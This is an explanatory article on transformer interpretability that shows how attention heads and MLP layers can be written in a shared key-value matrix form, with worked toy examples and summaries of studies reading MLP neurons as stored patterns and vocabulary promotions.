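# Interpreting transformers by writing attention heads and MLP layers in a common form

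## What attention heads and MLP layers compute

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text and predicts, at each position, what comes next. Attention layers, which move information between positions, alternate with multilayer-perceptron (MLP) layers, which transform the information at each position separately. Many papers call MLP layers feed-forward layers.

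One can rewrite an attention head, the unit of an attention layer, in the form of an MLP layer, and an MLP layer as a set of attention heads. Both also fit a common form made of matrix products and one nonlinear step. This is of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights what computation it performs. Attention heads and MLP layers are usually written with very different formulas, and researchers have tended to study them with separate tools. If they share a form, a method that works on one might work on the other.

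### Tokens, the residual stream and vocabulary scores

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often with about 50,000 entries. An embedding matrix W_E has one row of d numbers for each vocabulary entry. The model looks up the row for each token in the text and stacks these rows into a matrix X, with one row per position.

Each layer computes something from X and adds the result back to X. Engineers call this addition a skip connection, because the old X bypasses the layer unchanged. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one attention layer followed by one MLP layer as

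X_mid = X + Attn(X)

X_next = X_mid + MLP(X_mid)

The vector that accumulates in this way at each position is the residual stream. After the last layer, it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the source of much of this vocabulary, describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers affect one another only through what they add to it. Its individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, doesn't change the model's behavior.

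To make a prediction, the model multiplies a row of the final X by an unembedding matrix W_U, giving one score (a logit) for each vocabulary entry. Softmax then turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities by replacing each s_k with exp(s_k) and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so each layer's contribution to the stream contributes separately to the logits, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. In the simplest model, which has no layers, the logits come from the product W_E W_U alone. Its predictions depend only on the current token, so at best it can learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

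Vectors here are rows, and matrices multiply them from the right. Elhage and colleagues use column vectors, so every product of weights below is in the reverse of their order. For example, their W_U W_E is W_E W_U here.

### One attention head

A head has four weight matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V each map the d numbers of the residual stream down to a smaller space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and W_O maps back up. Computer code keeps the four apart for speed. For analysis it is better to multiply them together in pairs, as Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, do in row notation:

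W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ / √d_head

W_OV = W_V W_O

h(X) = softmax(X W_QK Xᵀ) X W_OV

The innermost part of the last formula, x_i W_QK x_jᵀ, scores how well position j suits position i. A causal mask then removes the scores for every j later than i, since a model that predicts the next token must not use later positions. Applying softmax to each row of the remaining scores gives the attention pattern A, whose rows each sum to one. The head then adds the weighted average Σ_j A_ij x_j W_OV to position i.

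A toy example with d = 2 and two positions shows the arithmetic. Let x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1). Let W_QK have ln 3 in its lower-left corner and zeros elsewhere, and let W_OV have 4 in its upper-left corner and zeros elsewhere. At position 2, the score for position 1 is ln 3 and the score for position 2 is 0. Their exponentials are 3 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. W_OV maps x₁ to (4, 0) and x₂ to (0, 0), so the head adds (3, 0), and the residual stream at position 2 becomes (3, 1). Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its residual stream becomes (5, 0).

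The query-key matrix W_QK alone determined the attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the output-value matrix W_OV alone determined what information the head moved. An analyst can therefore study where a head attends and what it moves separately. Heads in the same layer can also be studied separately, because the layer's output equals the sum of the outputs from running each head alone. The usual description stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix, but splitting that matrix into one block per head gives the same sum.

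Two features of current models complicate the formula. First, Zhang and colleagues note that modern language models typically use rotary positional embeddings (RoPE), which rotate the query vector x_i W_Q and the key vector x_j W_K according to their positions. The score then depends on the distance between i and j as well as on their contents, so a single fixed W_QK describes the head at only one distance. RoPE does not change W_OV. Second, some recent models use ordinary attention in only a fraction of their layers. Raschka (2025) reports in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear have three layers of a linear variant, which needs less compute, for every layer of full attention. The softmax formula does not cover the linear layers.

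### One MLP layer and its activation function

An MLP layer applies a matrix, then a nonlinear function φ to each resulting number, then a second matrix:

m(X) = φ(X W_in) W_out

Each hidden unit is a neuron. Neuron j has a read vector r_j, which is a column of W_in, and a write vector w_j, which is a row of W_out. At a position with residual vector x, the neuron computes the pre-activation z_j = x · r_j and adds φ(z_j) w_j to the stream. The layer's output is the sum of these terms over all neurons. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Because φ acts on each z_j separately, the architecture picks out individual neurons as units, but not individual coordinates of the stream.

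The table lists the three activation functions used below. In it, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic sigmoid, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The third column gives the gate, φ(z)/z, the input-dependent number that multiplies an otherwise linear path from r to w.

| Function | φ(z) | Gate | φ(2) | φ(−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(z, 0) | 1 if z > 0, otherwise 0 | 2 | 0 |
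| GeLU | z Φ(z) | Φ(z) | 1.954 | −0.159 |
| SiLU | z σ(z) | σ(z) | 1.762 | −0.269 |

Suppose the layer in the toy case has two neurons, with r₁ = (1, −1), w₁ = (0, 1), r₂ = (−1, 2) and w₂ = (1, 0). At position 2, x is now (3, 1), so the pre-activations are 2 and −1. With ReLU, the second neuron contributes nothing and the layer adds (0, 2). With SiLU, the layer adds (−0.269, 1.762). ReLU leaves positive pre-activations unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, whereas GeLU and SiLU reduce them gradually, so a negative pre-activation still produces a small negative output.

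Most open models now use none of the three in this plain form. They use SwiGLU, which reads the stream twice and multiplies the readings:

m(X) = (SiLU(X W_gate) ⊙ X W_in) W_out

Here ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. A hidden unit has a third vector g, a column of W_gate, and writes SiLU(x · g)(x · r) w. The gate SiLU(x · g) multiplies the linear reading x · r and depends on a different direction in the stream. A plain SiLU neuron's activation never falls below about −0.28, but a SwiGLU unit's value can be much more negative. If x · g = 2 and x · r = −3, the value is 1.762 × (−3), or about −5.3.

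Raschka, who compares the designs of open-weight models up to April 2026, reports that SwiGLU has replaced GeLU. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists SwiGLU for the Qwen2.5 series, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and several models from Mistral AI. Google's Gemma 2 uses GeGLU, which has GeLU in place of SwiGLU's SiLU. Many of the newest models also replace the single MLP layer with a mixture of experts, in which a router picks a few MLPs out of many for each token (9 active out of 256 or so in DeepSeek V3). Because each expert is an MLP, the analysis of one MLP applies to each expert once the router has picked it.

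The move to SwiGLU does not seem to rest on a large gain in quality. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.2 billion parameters with the same recipe and scored them on twelve benchmarks. The SwiGLU baseline averaged 0.4829 and GeGLU 0.4834, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Squared ReLU, which has no second reading, scored slightly higher at 0.4878, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of designs tested. The choice still matters a good deal for the rewritings, because a derivation for a neuron with one reading does not automatically carry over to a unit with two.

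### Normalisation

The formulas so far leave out a step. Transformers rescale the residual vector around each layer to keep the numbers in a workable range during training. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ and adds a learned bias β. RMSNorm omits the mean and the bias. In the notation of *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* (2026),

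RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √((1/d) Σ x_i² + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With all gains at one and no bias, LayerNorm turns the vector (3, 1) into (1, −1), and RMSNorm turns it into roughly (1.34, 0.45). Among the models in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), the older Pythia-1b uses LayerNorm, while the Llama, Mistral and Qwen2 models use RMSNorm.

An analyst can fold most of layer normalisation into the weights that read the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map and that the gains are a fixed diagonal matrix, so both can be multiplied into those weights. The bias can be folded in too, if one adds a coordinate to the stream that always equals one. The only part that one cannot absorb in advance is the division at each position by a single number, because that number depends on the input. The formulas for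 h(X) and m(X) still hold if X means the normalised stream.

This assumes the arrangement in GPT-2 and most later models, where each layer normalises its own input and leaves the stream unchanged. The original 2017 transformer normalised the stream after each addition. OLMo 2 normalises a layer's output before adding it to the stream, and Gemma 3 normalises both the input and the output. In OLMo 2, the divisor for an attention layer depends on the sum of all its heads' outputs, so the heads do not contribute fully independently.

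### Why MLP layers became the obstacle

Elhage and colleagues studied toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. They called leaving out the MLPs a dramatic simplification, and said they did it partly because the result was elegant and partly because they had made much less progress on MLP layers than on attention heads.

In a transformer without MLP layers, separating W_QK from W_OV makes much of the computation interpretable. If the attention patterns from one run are held fixed, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. In a one-layer model, one can multiply the weights into tables whose rows and columns are vocabulary tokens. The table W_E W_OV W_U gives, for each token a head might attend to, how much attending to it raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. The table W_E W_QK W_Eᵀ shows which tokens attend to which. One can read rules from these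 tables, such as "keep … in mind", where an earlier "keep" raises the score of "mind" after "in".

The tables also explained the model's mistakes. A single head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This happens because one table relates "keep" to "in" and "at", the other relates it to "mind" and "bay", and no table relates all three words. The authors found such errors frequently. The result is small, but it predicts a model's behaviour from its weights, which is what interpretability researchers want.

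This analysis does not extend through an MLP layer. The pre-activations are still linear in the residual stream, and the write vectors are still linear in their effect on it, but the GeLU in between prevents multiplying the two matrices together. MLP layers also hold most of the model's weights. In the classical design, attention has four matrices of about d² weights each, and an MLP layer with 4d neurons has two matrices of 4d² each, or two thirds of the total. The share is similar in SwiGLU designs. The 360-million-parameter model in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) has three MLP matrices of 3d² weights and four attention matrices of d², which puts 69 per cent of the weights in the MLP layers. Many heads interact with MLP layers, so the share of the model that can be understood while ignoring those layers is smaller than the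 remaining third. Elhage and colleagues concluded that "more complete understanding will require progress on MLP layers". In a comment added in February 2023, Chris Olah, a co-author, still called the lack of traction on MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness.

One response was to look for better units than neurons, because researchers suspected that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Huben and Morris instead argued that if an MLP layer is a sum of attention heads, then techniques for attention-only transformers should apply to it. Rewriting a neuron as an attention head doesn't change the function it computes, so if the neuron's read vector responds to a mix of unrelated things, the head will too. A common form can still allow methods to transfer, but how much transfers depends on how close the match is.

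### Exact, approximate and structural equivalence

Authors in this area say that one layer "is" another, or that one can "view" it as another, but these claims differ considerably in strength. It helps to distinguish three levels.

Two forms are exactly equivalent if they give the same output on every input, apart from rounding. Huben and Morris prove that a SiLU neuron is exactly equivalent to a single attention head whose mask lets each position attend only to itself and to a bias token, an extra position with fixed content.

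A rewritten component is approximate if its outputs agree with the original's within a stated error. For a GeLU neuron, the same construction gives SiLU(1.702z)/1.702 instead of GeLU(z), and Huben and Morris give the largest difference as 0.0203. At z = 2, the substitute gives 1.936 and GeLU gives 1.954. The largest difference is for one activation; in a whole layer, each neuron's error multiplies its write vector, and the errors may add up or partly cancel.

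The similarity is structural if the two layers share a formula but fill it with different parts. Zhang and colleagues recall the common description of an MLP layer as a key-value memory. Like a head, the layer matches a vector against keys and adds up values according to the match. But an MLP layer's keys are fixed weights, whereas a head computes its keys from the text. The MLP layer's match strengths also don't have to lie between zero and one, as softmax attention weights do. In the toy layer above with SiLU, they were 1.762 and −0.269.

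## Writing both layers as one chain of matrices

The comparison of an MLP layer to a key-value memory becomes precise once both kinds of layer stand in one formula:

F(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V

Here x is the residual vector at one position. Each row of K is a key, and the corresponding row of V is its value. The product x Kᵀ gives one score per key, f turns the scores into weights, and the layer uses those weights to sum the values.

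### Fitting each layer to the formula

An MLP layer, φ(x W_in) W_out, already has this shape. Its read vectors are the columns of W_in, so K is W_inᵀ. V is W_out, and f applies φ to each score separately. Many older models also have biases. For instance, *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) defines the layer as max(0, x W₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂. The constant coordinate that absorbs LayerNorm's bias can also absorb b₁, if we add the matching entry of b₁ to each key's entry for that coordinate. To absorb b₂, we can add a neuron whose score is always 1 and whose write vector is b₂, since ReLU leaves 1 unchanged.

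For a head, take one row of the formula for h(X):

h(x_i) = softmax(x_i W_QK Xᵀ) X W_OV

W_QK Xᵀ is the transpose of X W_QKᵀ, so setting K = X W_QKᵀ and V = X W_OV gives the common formula, where f includes both the causal mask and the softmax. In a model with rotary embeddings, K has to be recomputed for each querying position.

Both steps are exact, but the two layers match only in structure. The observation is old. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits it to Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer, and says that replacing ReLU with softmax turns an MLP layer into attention. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Flash Multi-Head Feed-Forward Network*, set the two formulas side by side and call an MLP layer "attention over parameters". The table lists the differences.

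| | MLP layer | Attention head |
|---|---|---|
| Keys K | W_inᵀ, fixed after training | X W_QKᵀ, computed from the text |
| Values V | W_out, fixed after training | X W_OV, computed from the text |
| Step f | φ on each score separately | softmax over all scores together |
| Normalisation | none; weights may be negative or exceed one | weights lie between zero and one and sum to one |
| Hidden width (rows of K) | number of neurons, often 4d | number of positions, which grows with the text |
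| Mask | none | hides later positions |

A small example shows how much depends on f. Keep the two positions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the query-key matrix of the earlier toy head, with ln 3 in row 2, column 1 and zeros elsewhere, but let W_OV be diagonal with entries 1 and 2. Then K has the rows (0, ln 3) and (0, 0), and V has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2). At position 2 the scores are ln 3 and 0. Softmax turns them into 3/4 and 1/4, so the head's output is

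0.75 × (1, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 2) = (0.75, 0.5)

If f is ReLU and K and V are unchanged, the same chain of matrices computes a different function. The weights are then the scores themselves, 1.099 and 0, and the output is (1.099, 0).

The two choices of f also respond differently to changes in the scores. Subtracting 2 from both scores doesn't change the softmax output, which depends only on their difference, but it reduces the ReLU output to zero. Doubling both scores doubles the ReLU output and changes the softmax weights to 0.9 and 0.1. Adding a key lowers the softmax weights of all the other keys, whereas adding a neuron doesn't change the other neurons' activations.

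Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, compare the layers in much the same way but attach less importance to normalisation. They regard it mainly as an aid to stable training, since several linear variants of attention replace the softmax denominator with a simpler rescaling. That view is reasonable for designing a new architecture, but it doesn't help an analyst rewrite a trained head, because removing the denominator changes the head's output.

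Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested a full swap of f by replacing the MLP layers of small language models with multi-head attention over learned keys and values. K and V stayed fixed, as in an MLP layer, but softmax computed the weights. At 128 and 370 million parameters, these models did notably worse than a SwiGLU baseline with the same number of parameters. But the shared formula also led the researchers to a useful design, in which MLP layers are split into heads like attention layers. A plain split stopped being competitive above about 128 million parameters. They attributed this to the hidden width, which rose from 16 to 45 times the width of a head as the models grew, compared with a ratio of about 8/3 in a standard SwiGLU layer. After they divided each head's neurons into smaller parallel groups, the models beat the baseline at every size up to 1.3 billion parameters.

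### SwiGLU as a change of f

With two readings, x · g and x · r, but only one write vector w, a SwiGLU unit doesn't fit the formula if f must turn each score into one weight. Zhang, Hu and colleagues get round this by changing f. They stack the gate vectors and the read vectors into one K with twice as many rows as V:

K = [W_gateᵀ ; W_inᵀ]

f(x Kᵀ) = SiLU(x W_gate) ⊙ (x W_in)

The function f now takes 2m scores and returns m weights, one for each pair. For the earlier unit with scores 2 and −3, it returns the single weight −5.3. The authors conclude that SwiGLU is a variant of attention "in a broad sense". The qualification is needed because each weight now depends on the product of two scores, which has no counterpart in an ordinary head.

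Zhong and colleagues keep one key per value and treat the second reading as an additional factor. They describe the SiLU-activated reading as the match between input and key, and the plain linear reading as the gate. These labels are reversed in most code, where W_gate feeds the SiLU. Neither labelling is wrong, since the two readings can be multiplied in either order, but readers have to check which one an author calls the gate.

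### Holding the gates fixed

There is another way to bring the layers together, and it puts the nonlinear step somewhere else. A neuron's activation is its gate, φ(z)/z, times its pre-activation z. At z = 0 the usual activation functions return zero, so any finite gate will do there. Run the model on one text, record the neuron's gate at every position, and place these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix G that is zero elsewhere. The column X r holds the neuron's pre-activations at all positions, so the neuron and the head are

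neuron: G X r w

head: A X W_OV

Since r is a column and w is a row, r w is a d-by-d matrix whose rows are all multiples of w, so it has rank one. A neuron is therefore a head with a diagonal pattern and a rank-one output-value matrix. This follows from the definitions for any activation function that returns zero at zero.

| Unit | Gate at one position | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 if x · r > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 |
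| SiLU | σ(x · r) | between 0 and 1 |
| GeLU | Φ(x · r) | between 0 and 1 |
| SwiGLU | SiLU(x · g) | from about −0.28 upwards, with no upper limit |

G is still not an attention pattern, because each of its rows sums to the gate rather than to one. For a SiLU neuron with gate 0.881, a softmax would have to place the other 0.119 on something that contributes nothing. The bias token in Huben and Morris's construction serves this purpose. A SwiGLU gate can be negative or greater than one, so no single softmax weight can equal it.

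At one position, the frozen neurons of a layer add up to a single matrix. In the earlier toy layer with SiLU, x was (3, 1) and the pre-activations were 2 and −1, so the gates are 0.881 and 0.269. The sum 0.881 r₁w₁ + 0.269 r₂w₂ is the matrix with rows (−0.269, 0.881) and (0.538, −0.881). Multiplying (3, 1) by it gives (−0.269, 1.762), which is what the layer added before. In general, the matrix at position i is W_in D_i W_out, where D_i is the diagonal matrix of the neurons' gates at that position. Its rank is at most the number of neurons with a nonzero gate.

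The same algebra also shows how the layers differ. A head applies the same W_OV at every position and varies which positions it averages, while an MLP layer applies a different matrix at each position and never mixes positions.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied this idea to whole models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. For a given text, he computed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs, while treating the attention patterns, activation gates and normalisation divisors as constants. This Jacobian contains one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduced the model's final output vector with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. The ordinary Jacobian, which also includes the derivatives of the gates, did not reproduce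 the output.

Golden's matrices had very low effective rank. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most", and the leading output directions decoded to words such as "most" and "one". The small reconstruction error is strong evidence that the algebra and code are right, but weaker evidence about interpretation, because the error would be just as small for any model built from these parts, even if its directions meant nothing.

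In a SwiGLU unit, one must also choose which factor to freeze. Golden freezes SiLU(x · g) and keeps x · r as the linear reading, but one could instead freeze σ(x · g)(x · r) and keep x · g. If x · g is 2 and x · r is −3, his choice gives 1.762 times −3, and the alternative gives −2.642 times 2. Both products are about −5.3, but the linear reading is along r in the first and along g in the second, so a claim that a unit "reads" a certain direction in the stream depends on this choice.

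### Regrouping the products

Matrix multiplication is associative, so an analyst may place the brackets wherever they help. With the pattern fixed, a head's output is a product of four matrices, and three groupings are useful:

A (X W_V) W_O = (A X)(W_V W_O) = A (X W_V W_O)

Ordinary code uses the leftmost grouping, which computes small value vectors, averages them, and maps the result back up to the size of the residual vectors. *UMoE* (Yang, Wang and Li, 2025) calls the rightmost grouping post-mixing and the middle one pre-mixing, because the middle one averages the residual vectors before multiplying them by any weight matrix. After averaging, a head in the pre-mixing form applies two matrices, which together are an MLP layer with no activation function.

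The groupings are no longer equal if there is an activation function between W_V and W_O. Suppose a head has one value dimension, the two positions have values 4 and −4, and the attention weights are 3/4 and 1/4. Averaging first gives 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives 4 and 0, whose weighted average is 3.

Researchers have built models in both orders. Yang and colleagues averaged first and used the same set of two-matrix experts for attention and MLP layers. The layers differed only in whether an expert received an average over positions or the vector at one position. On held-out web text, their smaller model, with 540 million parameters, reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 20.44, compared with 21.19 for a similar mixture-of-experts model that used experts only in its MLP layers. At about 3.7 billion parameters the gap was much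 smaller, 15.95 against 16.09, and the shared design used somewhat more computation at both sizes. So the two kinds of layer can share weights without raising perplexity if they are trained to do so. The experiment did not test whether the weights of an ordinary model are interchangeable.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers*, applied the activation first:

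A φ(X W_V) W_O

If every position attends only to itself, A is the identity matrix and this is an MLP layer. This result is approximate because an ordinary softmax never gives another visible position a weight of exactly zero, so A can only approach the identity. The module can also approach a plain head. GeLU(z) is close to z/2 near zero, so one can shrink W_V until all the pre-activations are tiny and enlarge W_O to compensate.

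They then compared image classifiers that had this module in every layer with otherwise identical classifiers that had plain attention and no MLP layers. Adding the GeLU, which has no parameters, raised accuracy by 5.5 to 7.6 percentage points on two standard sets of small images. The activation function that is absent from "an MLP layer without an activation function" therefore considerably affects what a network can learn.

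### What the rank reveals

Grouping the weights together also shows a limit on each head. W_OV is a d × d matrix, but its rank is at most d_head, the width of the space between W_V and W_O. With d = 768 and d_head = 64, a head can carry at most 64 independent directions from one position to another and loses the rest. The same bound holds for W_QK, so a head's scores depend on at most 64 directions of the querying position and 64 of the attended one. A neuron is limited to one input direction and one output direction.

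W_V and W_O affect the head's output only through their product, W_OV. Multiplying W_V on the right by any invertible matrix and W_O on the left by its inverse leaves the output unchanged, though the individual value coordinates can change. The same change to an MLP layer's weights would generally alter its output, because φ acts on each hidden coordinate separately.

The grouped matrices also take and return vectors the same size as the residual stream, so one can compare these vectors with word embeddings. In the informal blog post *Reframing Attention*, McCormick multiplied embeddings by the W_QK of individual heads in BERT-base, an older language model, and looked up the nearest vocabulary entries. For the word "happy" and one head in the first layer, these were "make", "making", "made", "makes" and "people". He interprets the result as the kind of word the head attends to from "happy".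 This is a single example, and it ranks words by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, whereas the head's real scores depend on length. The method is a quick way to form a guess about a head, but the guess needs testing on actual attention patterns.

The factored form is better for computation. At d = 768, W_V and W_O together hold about 98,000 numbers, while their product holds about 590,000. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping a long product split at its narrowest point. For a 50,000-token vocabulary, the vocabulary table W_E W_OV W_U has some 2.5 billion entries, but its rank is at most d_head. Its nonzero eigenvalues equal those of the 64-by-64 matrix W_O W_U W_E W_V, so one can compute them on a laptop.

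Engineers also use regrouping. As McCormick recounts, DeepSeek-V2 compresses each position into a latent vector of 512 numbers, then expands that vector into keys and values with further matrices. After training, engineers can multiply the key expansion matrix into W_Q and the value expansion matrix into W_O, so the model needs to store only the compressed vectors.

### Two heads in a row

Regrouping becomes more powerful when one layer reads what another has written. Take two attention layers with one head each, and write A₁ and A₂ for their patterns and W₁ and W₂ for their output-value matrices. After the first layer, the stream is

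X₁ = X + A₁ X W₁

The second layer adds A₂ X₁ W₂. Substituting for X₁ and multiplying out gives

X₂ = X + A₁ X W₁ + A₂ X W₂ + (A₂ A₁) X (W₁ W₂)

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. Each term is one route from the input to the output, passing through neither head, one of them, or both. The last term has the form of a head, with pattern A₂A₁ and output-value matrix W₁W₂, and they call it a virtual attention head. The later layer's pattern goes on the left, while in row notation the earlier layer's weights go on the left.

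Let the first head be the one from the worked example. Its pattern A₁ has rows (1, 0) and (3/4, 1/4), and W₁ is diagonal with entries 1 and 2. Suppose that the second head, at position 2, attends equally to both positions, and that W₂ swaps the two coordinates. The second row of A₂A₁ is then

½ (1, 0) + ½ (3/4, 1/4) = (7/8, 1/8)

These weights again sum to one. W₁W₂ has rows (0, 1) and (2, 0), so the virtual head contributes (0.25, 0.875) at position 2. Running the heads one after the other gives the same numbers.

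A virtual head can do things that neither of its component heads does alone. Two heads that each attend to the previous token combine into one that attends two tokens back. A head that finds the previous clause and a head that finds the subject of a clause could combine into one that finds the subject of the previous clause. The rank of W₁W₂ is also at most d_head, and it is lower if the second head reads few of the directions that the first one writes.

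The number of routes grows quickly with depth. With 12 heads per layer, there are 13² = 169 routes through two layers and about 23 trillion through twelve. With the gates held fixed, neurons add many more routes to the same expansion, with G in place of A and r w in place of W_OV.

The neat product hides a dependence. A₂ is not a given matrix. The second head computes it from the stream that the first head has already changed, so its scores are

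X₁ W_QK X₁ᵀ, with X₁ = X + A₁ X W₁

The first head's output can enter the second head's attention scores through the queries, the keys or both. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-composition and K-composition, and use V-composition for the case that gives a virtual head. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses the same division to disable one pathway at a time in a two-layer model. Only V-composition reduces to a product of patterns and a product of weights. Q- and K-composition pass through the second head's softmax, so freezing A₂ hides their effects.

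In the small models researchers have examined, how earlier heads influence later attention patterns mattered more than virtual heads. Elhage and colleagues measured the effect of virtual heads in a two-layer model by recording all the attention patterns, then rerunning the model with those patterns fixed and the paths through two heads removed. The loss barely changed. K-composition, however, produced the model's most important mechanism, the induction head. At each position, a first-layer head records which token came before. When "Harry" appears a second time, a second-layer head attends to the position whose preceding token was "Harry", which holds "Potter", and raises the score of "Potter" as the next token. Multiplying out only the W_OV matrices would reveal the copying but not how the head selects the position to copy from.

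The paper's original measure of composition had a bug. The corrected figure shows more interaction between heads than first reported, but the finding about the role of K-composition still holds. The paper also speculates that virtual heads will matter more in larger models.

### Frozen gates and missing divisors

Frozen gates depend on the input, and treating them as a property of the weights is a common error. The toy MLP matrix above was right for x = (3, 1). At x = (1, 3), the pre-activations are −2 and 5, and the layer adds (4.967, −0.238), but the old matrix gives (1.345, −1.762). With ReLU, one matrix works for every input that activates the same neurons, but with SiLU or GeLU, almost any change of input changes the gates.

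Attention patterns become outdated in the same way when the input changes. If position 1 in the worked example changes from (1, 0) to (2, 0), the head's weights at position 2 change from 3/4 and 1/4 to 0.9 and 0.1, and its output becomes (1.8, 0.2). Applying the old weights to the new input would give (1.5, 0.5).

The frozen matrix is unreliable even for small changes, because a neuron's gate can differ from its slope. A SiLU neuron at z = 2 has a gate of 0.881 and a slope of 1.091. Raising z to 2.1 raises the activation by 0.109, whereas the frozen gate predicts 0.088. Despite the title of his paper, Golden states explicitly that his matrices reproduce the output only at the exact input for which he computed them. They decompose an output the model has already produced, so predicting the effect of an edit requires running the model again.

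The other frequent omission is layer normalisation. The second head takes X₁ as input after each row has been divided by its own size. If S is the diagonal matrix of the reciprocals of these sizes, the pattern of the virtual head is A₂ S A₁ instead of A₂A₁. In the two-head example, the rows of X₁ are (2, 0) and (0.75, 1.5), and RMSNorm with unit gains divides them by 1.414 and 1.186. The virtual head's weights at position 2 become 0.670 and 0.105. They no longer sum to one, and their ratio falls from 7 to about 6.4.

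Golden recorded S along with the patterns and gates, which makes the expansion exact for that text. Elhage and colleagues point out that paths through different layers still have different divisors, so the sizes of their weight products alone don't show which path contributes more.

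## Reading an MLP layer as attention over fixed keys and values

In the key-value form of an MLP layer, each neuron has a fixed key, its read vector r, and a fixed value, its write vector w, so an analyst can study each key-value pair separately. A layer with random weights fits this form equally well, so we need empirical evidence to tell whether a trained model's keys match recognisable patterns in text and whether its values mean anything.

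### Keys as patterns, values as next words

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 ReLU neurons per layer. They sampled ten neurons from each layer, computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs"), and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations for each neuron. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

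The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average. A neuron in layer 1 responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes", one in layer 13 to prefixes ending in a time range, and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word. Patterns based on topic were more common from layer 10 onwards.

To study the values, the researchers multiplied each write vector by the unembedding matrix W_U and compared the top-scoring token with the word that followed the neuron's strongest prefix. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5 per cent, compared with 0.0004 per cent for random guessing. Keys and values are therefore linked, but few neurons pass this strict test even in the upper layers. The clearest cases look like stored phrases. One neuron in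 layer 15 has "part" as its top token, and "part" was the next word after 92 per cent of its 50 strongest prefixes, as in "owing in large part".

The layer combines many entries rather than looking up a single one. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its neurons.

### Values that promote vocabulary items

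Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked more closely at the write vectors. If a neuron has activation a, it changes the logits from x W_U to

(x + a w) W_U = x W_U + a (w W_U)

The vector w W_U holds one fixed score s_t for each token t, and the input text affects only the activation a. Before softmax renormalises, the neuron multiplies the probability of token t by exp(a s_t). This factor ranks the tokens in the same order for every positive a, so a list of the top tokens can describe the neuron.

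Annotators looked for themes among the top 30 tokens for each of 160 write vectors from the Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2. One GPT-2 neuron's top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Unlike the earlier study, this one also gave annotators the top tokens of random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. In the Wikipedia model, 55 per cent of the top tokens fitted a theme, compared with 23 per cent for random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37 and 16 per cent. The lists from real neurons were more coherent, but annotators also found themes in the random ones, and nearly two thirds of the GPT-2 tokens fitted no theme.

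In 2020 the researchers guessed that MLP layers might suppress the stream's leading candidate. The follow-up suggested that they mostly promote other candidates. In a larger GPT-2, the ten most influential neurons in a layer gave an average score of 1.3, and a highest score of 8.5, to a token that rose to first place and stayed there. Tokens that lost first place received an average of 0.1, so they fell mainly because other tokens rose.

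Geva and colleagues found more direct evidence by intervening on GPT-2. They hand-picked ten neurons whose top tokens included words like "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent. Ten neurons picked with an automatic toxicity grader lowered it only to 52.7 per cent, so the choice of neurons mattered. The hand-picked set also raised perplexity from 21.7 to 25.3.

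### Reading one neuron, step by step

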